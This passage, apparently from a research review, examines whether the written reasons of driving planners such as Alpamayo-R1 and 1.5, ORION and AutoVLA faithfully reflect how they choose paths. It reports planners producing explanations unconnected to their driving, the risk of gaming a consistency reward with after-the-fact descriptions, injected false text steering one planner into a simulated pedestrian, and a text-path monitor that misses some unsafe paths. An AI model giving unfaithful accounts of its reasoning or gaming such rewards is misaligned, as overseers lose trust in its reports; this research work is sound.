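Random noise lets the network generate several sentences for one scene, each describing a different future. Gumbel-softmax sampling picks the tokens in a way that lets errors in the predicted path train the sentence generator.

The decoder produces the path step by step. At each step, it assigns a weight to every token, so in "SlowDown, TurnLeft" it can use the first token early and the second later. A token that refers to another road user also gives the decoder that road user's current state.

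Fixed rules, rather than people, labelled 1.17 million of the 7.75 million training trajectories, based on their speed, turning, lane changes and overlap with other paths. The loss combines the path error with the sentence error wherever a label exists. These labels resemble the pseudo-labels of Sun and colleagues, except that each word is intended to mean the same thing in every scene. The rule for "Yield" still uses only the cars' motion, as those pseudo-labels do, so it can also apply to a car waiting at a red light.

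On the Argoverse dataset, the best of six 3-second paths from the model with words and attention had an ADE of 0.65 m, compared with 0.69 m for a plain decoder and 0.67 m for one with attention to other agents. The version with words but no attention mechanisms also scored 0.67 m. The words therefore improved accuracy only slightly. The generated sentences contained 85.7% of the labelled tokens. Kuo and colleagues did not count extra tokens as errors, because the labelling rules miss some manoeuvres, so this figure doesn't measure how often the sentences mention something that never happened.

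To test whether the words matter, the researchers replaced "turn left" with "turn right" in one scene, and the path changed accordingly. They don't report how often this works. They also compared how widely the paths spread with the generated sentence and with a blank one. The sentence reduced the uncertainty by 0.48 bits on average, whereas settling an even choice between left and right would remove 1 bit. The words influence the path, but the decoder also receives h₀, so information can bypass the sentence.

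Kuo and colleagues then trained a version on 40,000 Waymo trajectories with human-written captions. It produced the sentence "The agent slows down because light." The encoder they describe receives only tracks and lane centre lines, not the state of traffic lights, so the model can't have based its prediction on the light's colour, though the sentence may be true. The predictor has probably learned that people often mention a light when a car slows near a junction.

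### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a planner from NVIDIA that writes reasons in ordinary language. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments labelled with what it calls a "chain of causation". Earlier datasets often contained vague advice ("be cautious"), irrelevant details such as sunny weather, or events that happened after the driver had decided.

To avoid these problems, the labelling starts from a moment just before the car changes its behaviour, usually half a second earlier. The annotator lists possible causes using only the 2 seconds of video before that moment. The next 6 seconds show which decision the driver made, from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering. The annotator then writes a short explanation linking the decision to the causes that mattered. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and the language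 model GPT-5 produced the rest. GPT-5 also graded the automatic labels, and its grades agreed with people's 92% of the time.

This procedure stops an explanation from citing future events, but the annotators inferred the reasons for braking from video, since the drivers never reported them. In the terms of the draft ISO/IEC standard, these inferred reasons are justifications, which may differ from the drivers' actual rationales. A planner that imitates these justifications learns to write what an observer would find sensible, and this training doesn't require it to describe its own computation.

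Once the language model has written its text, its internal record of the images, past motion and text goes to a second network. That network starts from random noise and refines it into a series of accelerations and curvatures, *a*, in small steps of size δ:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r)$$

Here *o* is the images and past motion, *r* is the text, and *v* is the learned correction. The text can affect the path, but the network also receives *o* directly and could learn to ignore *r*.

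### Rewarding agreement between text and path

NVIDIA measured consistency with a program that converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour stated in the text. The planner receives a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The table gives results for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters. A language model graded the text's quality.

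| Training | Text quality (0–5) | Consistency | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for text quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Both, plus a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the text improved the explanations but made them match the planner's behaviour less often. Adding the consistency reward fixed this. However, a planner can earn that reward either by driving as its text describes or by describing the path it would have chosen anyway.

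Training on reasons also improved planning. In difficult scenes, the minADE over six paths fell by about an eighth, from 0.994 m for a version that outputs only paths to 0.868 m. A version trained with short action labels instead of reasons reached 0.928 m, so roughly half of the gain doesn't require reasons. In 75 simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. Training on explanations may have produced these gains just by improving the planner's hidden states, so they don't establish that the planner uses its text when driving.

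### True, consistent and causal

A planner's text can be true of the scene and agree with the path without having caused the path. Suppose a car approaches a red light behind a stationary van, and its planner outputs the text "stop for the red light" and a path that stops. The text is true and agrees with the path. To test whether it also caused the path, a researcher can replace it with "the light is green, keep driving" and leave the images unchanged. If the planner still outputs the same path, the text did not cause the stop, which may have been a response to the van.

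If the new text had made the car drive on, the text would have passed the causal test. The researcher would still have needed to edit the light in the image to find out whether the light was why the planner wrote "stop".

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked the first two properties by hand for Alpamayo 1.5, a successor with 10 billion parameters and further reinforcement learning. They collected 150 texts, each paired with a path, in simulations rebuilt from real drives. They found 100 texts reliable, meaning that they were true of the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Of the other 50 texts, 43 contained a claim that the scene did not support. Texts were reliable in 61 of the 75 cases about lane keeping but only 16 of the 42 about lane changes. The path matched 74 of the 100 reliable texts, so about half of all the pairs had both a reliable text and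 a matching path. They chose the scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may differ.

Another test found much lower consistency. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* looked at texts that mention a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA, a different planner, had a match in 187 of 202.

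The result for Alpamayo 1.5 may be too pessimistic. If a car moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend, its path still ends on the right, so the test marks a text that correctly describes the leftward move as wrong. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks improved when the checker received the path's position relative to the lane.

### Replacing the text

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained planners to write an analysis of the scene before outputting a 3-second path. When they replaced the driving decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the planner's score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. A planner trained without text scored 92.58, and one trained without text or cameras scored 92.92. But a planner trained with both text and cameras, and without its own speed, past positions or route, scored only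 54.56.

In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the vehicle's past motion. In every sample they inspected, the text still gave a correct argument for one direction while the path went the other way. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a byproduct of training. The evidence is strong for these planners, but the test they were scored on was easy to pass without reasoning. If a planner can score 92.92 over 3 seconds with no view of the road, a text about the road can add almost nothing. The swap also left the rest of the analysis in place.

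*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in the driving simulator CARLA and found that agreement between a planner's text and its driving can be a poor guide to whether the text causes the driving. ORION's text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Agreement was sometimes much lower for Alpamayo 1.5, with only 13% at medium range from a stopped car, partly because it kept producing text that recommended braking after its own car had already slowed to a very low speed.

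The ranking reversed when they replaced the texts. Inserting a text that ORION had written while braking into a scene with an empty road shortened the 3-second path by 0.44 m on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's path therefore responds to the text but not to its meaning. The texts were also unreliable, since up to 72% of those written as ORION approached a pedestrian in its lane mentioned something that wasn't there.

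Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, texts about a car or pedestrian ahead shortened its path, and a text recommending acceleration lengthened it slightly. When the text about a car was inserted continuously, the vehicle travelled 20 m less than normal in 5.9 seconds. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues removed the planner's own text and reinserted it using the same procedure, and individual predictions did not change.

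This influence can be dangerous. With text that falsely described the road as clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These effects are probably exaggerated, because Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real video and may rely more on text when the images are unfamiliar computer graphics.

The study of reasoning-action coupling ran a similar test on recorded drives. It subtracted the path change caused by a paraphrase, to exclude reactions to wording alone. The table gives the remaining change as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. ORION's results come from one dataset and the others from another.

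| Planner | Text deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% |

Removing the text changes the paths of ORION and AutoVLA more than changing the decision does. AutoVLA is another model whose stated decision agrees with its path but has little effect on it. On one dataset, its path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but inserting a decision from another scene moved the path only 1 cm more than a paraphrase did.

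The paper describes the link between text and path as weak overall. For Alpamayo 1.5, how weak the link looks depends on the comparison. Blanking every camera is an extreme change to compare against, and a wrong decision in the text still moved the end of the path 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did.

### Removing the text

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text changed its planned path no more than rewording the text did. False text can redirect this planner, but the text it generates itself may add little to what it gets from the images. However, as with internal factors, a removal test can miss the text's influence if the images carry the same information.

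Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, varied the influence of the text instead of just deleting it. At each step of producing a path, they computed the planner's correction with and without the text and combined the two:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

Setting *w* = 1 gives the original Alpamayo 1.5, and *w* = 0 removes the text. A small trained controller can also choose *w* at each step. The table gives the results for 300 simulated drives. A drive passes if the car stays on the road and causes no collision.

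| Weight of the text | Drives passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The text seems to help in these drives, although each setting had only one run per scene and a difference of nine drives could be due to chance. But when single plans were compared with recorded drives, removing the text reduced the error by 3.3%, and halving its influence reduced it by 10.3%. The text affects the path, but at full strength it often shifts the path too far.

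### How much of the path should depend on the text?

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the planner chose its path. Their strictest definition requires the text to carry everything that affects the path. For a single text *r*, it amounts to

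$$p\big(a \mid do(r = r'),\, o\big) = p(a \mid r') \quad \text{for every } r'$$

do(r = r′) means that a researcher replaces the text r with r′. The path must then follow r′, without any influence from the images that bypasses the text.

Alpamayo-R1 can't be expected to meet this definition, because the network that produces its path also receives the images. The definition is probably too strict for driving anyway. The planner needs the kerb's position to within 10 cm, which "Nudge left around the truck" doesn't specify. A more realistic requirement is that changing the stated decision changes the path in the matching direction, and that the text mentions the main influences on the decision.

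Foutter and colleagues prove that faithful text must pass a series of consistency checks, from the scene to the stated reasons and from the reasons to the path. Passing them doesn't prove that the text is faithful, since a planner can produce consistent text after choosing its path in some other way. They trained a model to make these checks and used it to reward a planner. On German roads, 61% of this planner's outputs passed every check, compared with 43% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. Its ADE was slightly worse, at 4.32 m instead of 4.17 m.

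They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner's text and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes versus three. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

### Useful text and mere commentary

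Written reasons are useful partly because they are easy to read and search. A passenger can read one sentence but not a list of Shapley values, and an engineer can search thousands of texts for mentions of pedestrians. Yu and colleagues also show how text could be useful even if it doesn't cause the path. They treat the text as a statement of what the vehicle should do and raise an alarm if the path doesn't match. Among text-path pairs with reliable texts, 27% of mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of matching ones.

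Even the best versions of such a monitor raised many false alarms, and some unsafe paths matched their texts. The researchers had also removed the unreliable third of the texts by hand, whereas a vehicle on the road would have to identify those texts by itself.

The opposing view is that the text is a commentary produced alongside the decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving planners, points out that some architectures compute the text and the path from the same visual features, but the path doesn't depend on the text. Both can then change together because the features changed. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj in which disturbing Alpamayo-R1's sensor input moved the path 5.3 times as far when the text also changed. This correlation is useful for a monitor, but a strong disturbance could have changed the text and the path independently.

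The experiments support the commentary view for ORION and for the planners that Song and colleagues trained, but only partly for Alpamayo 1.5, where the meaning of the text can change the path. Even there, "slow down" is best treated as a prediction to compare with the path, and "because of the cyclist" as a hypothesis to test by removing the cyclist from the image. When the study of reasoning-action coupling removed objects mentioned in the texts, the new texts no longer mentioned them. This suggests the texts depend on the scene, although the new paths did not always follow the new texts.

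None of these experiments tested how the explanations affect their readers. Yu's annotators judged whether texts were correct, and Foutter's compared texts from two versions of Alpamayo, but neither group had to decide when to rely on the vehicle. A controlled study could show one group the planner's own texts, another equally fluent texts from similar scenes, and a third no text. Each participant would predict the vehicle's path and decide whether to take over. If both kinds of text increased trust equally but neither helped participants foresee mistakes, the explanations would be making passengers more confident without making them safer.
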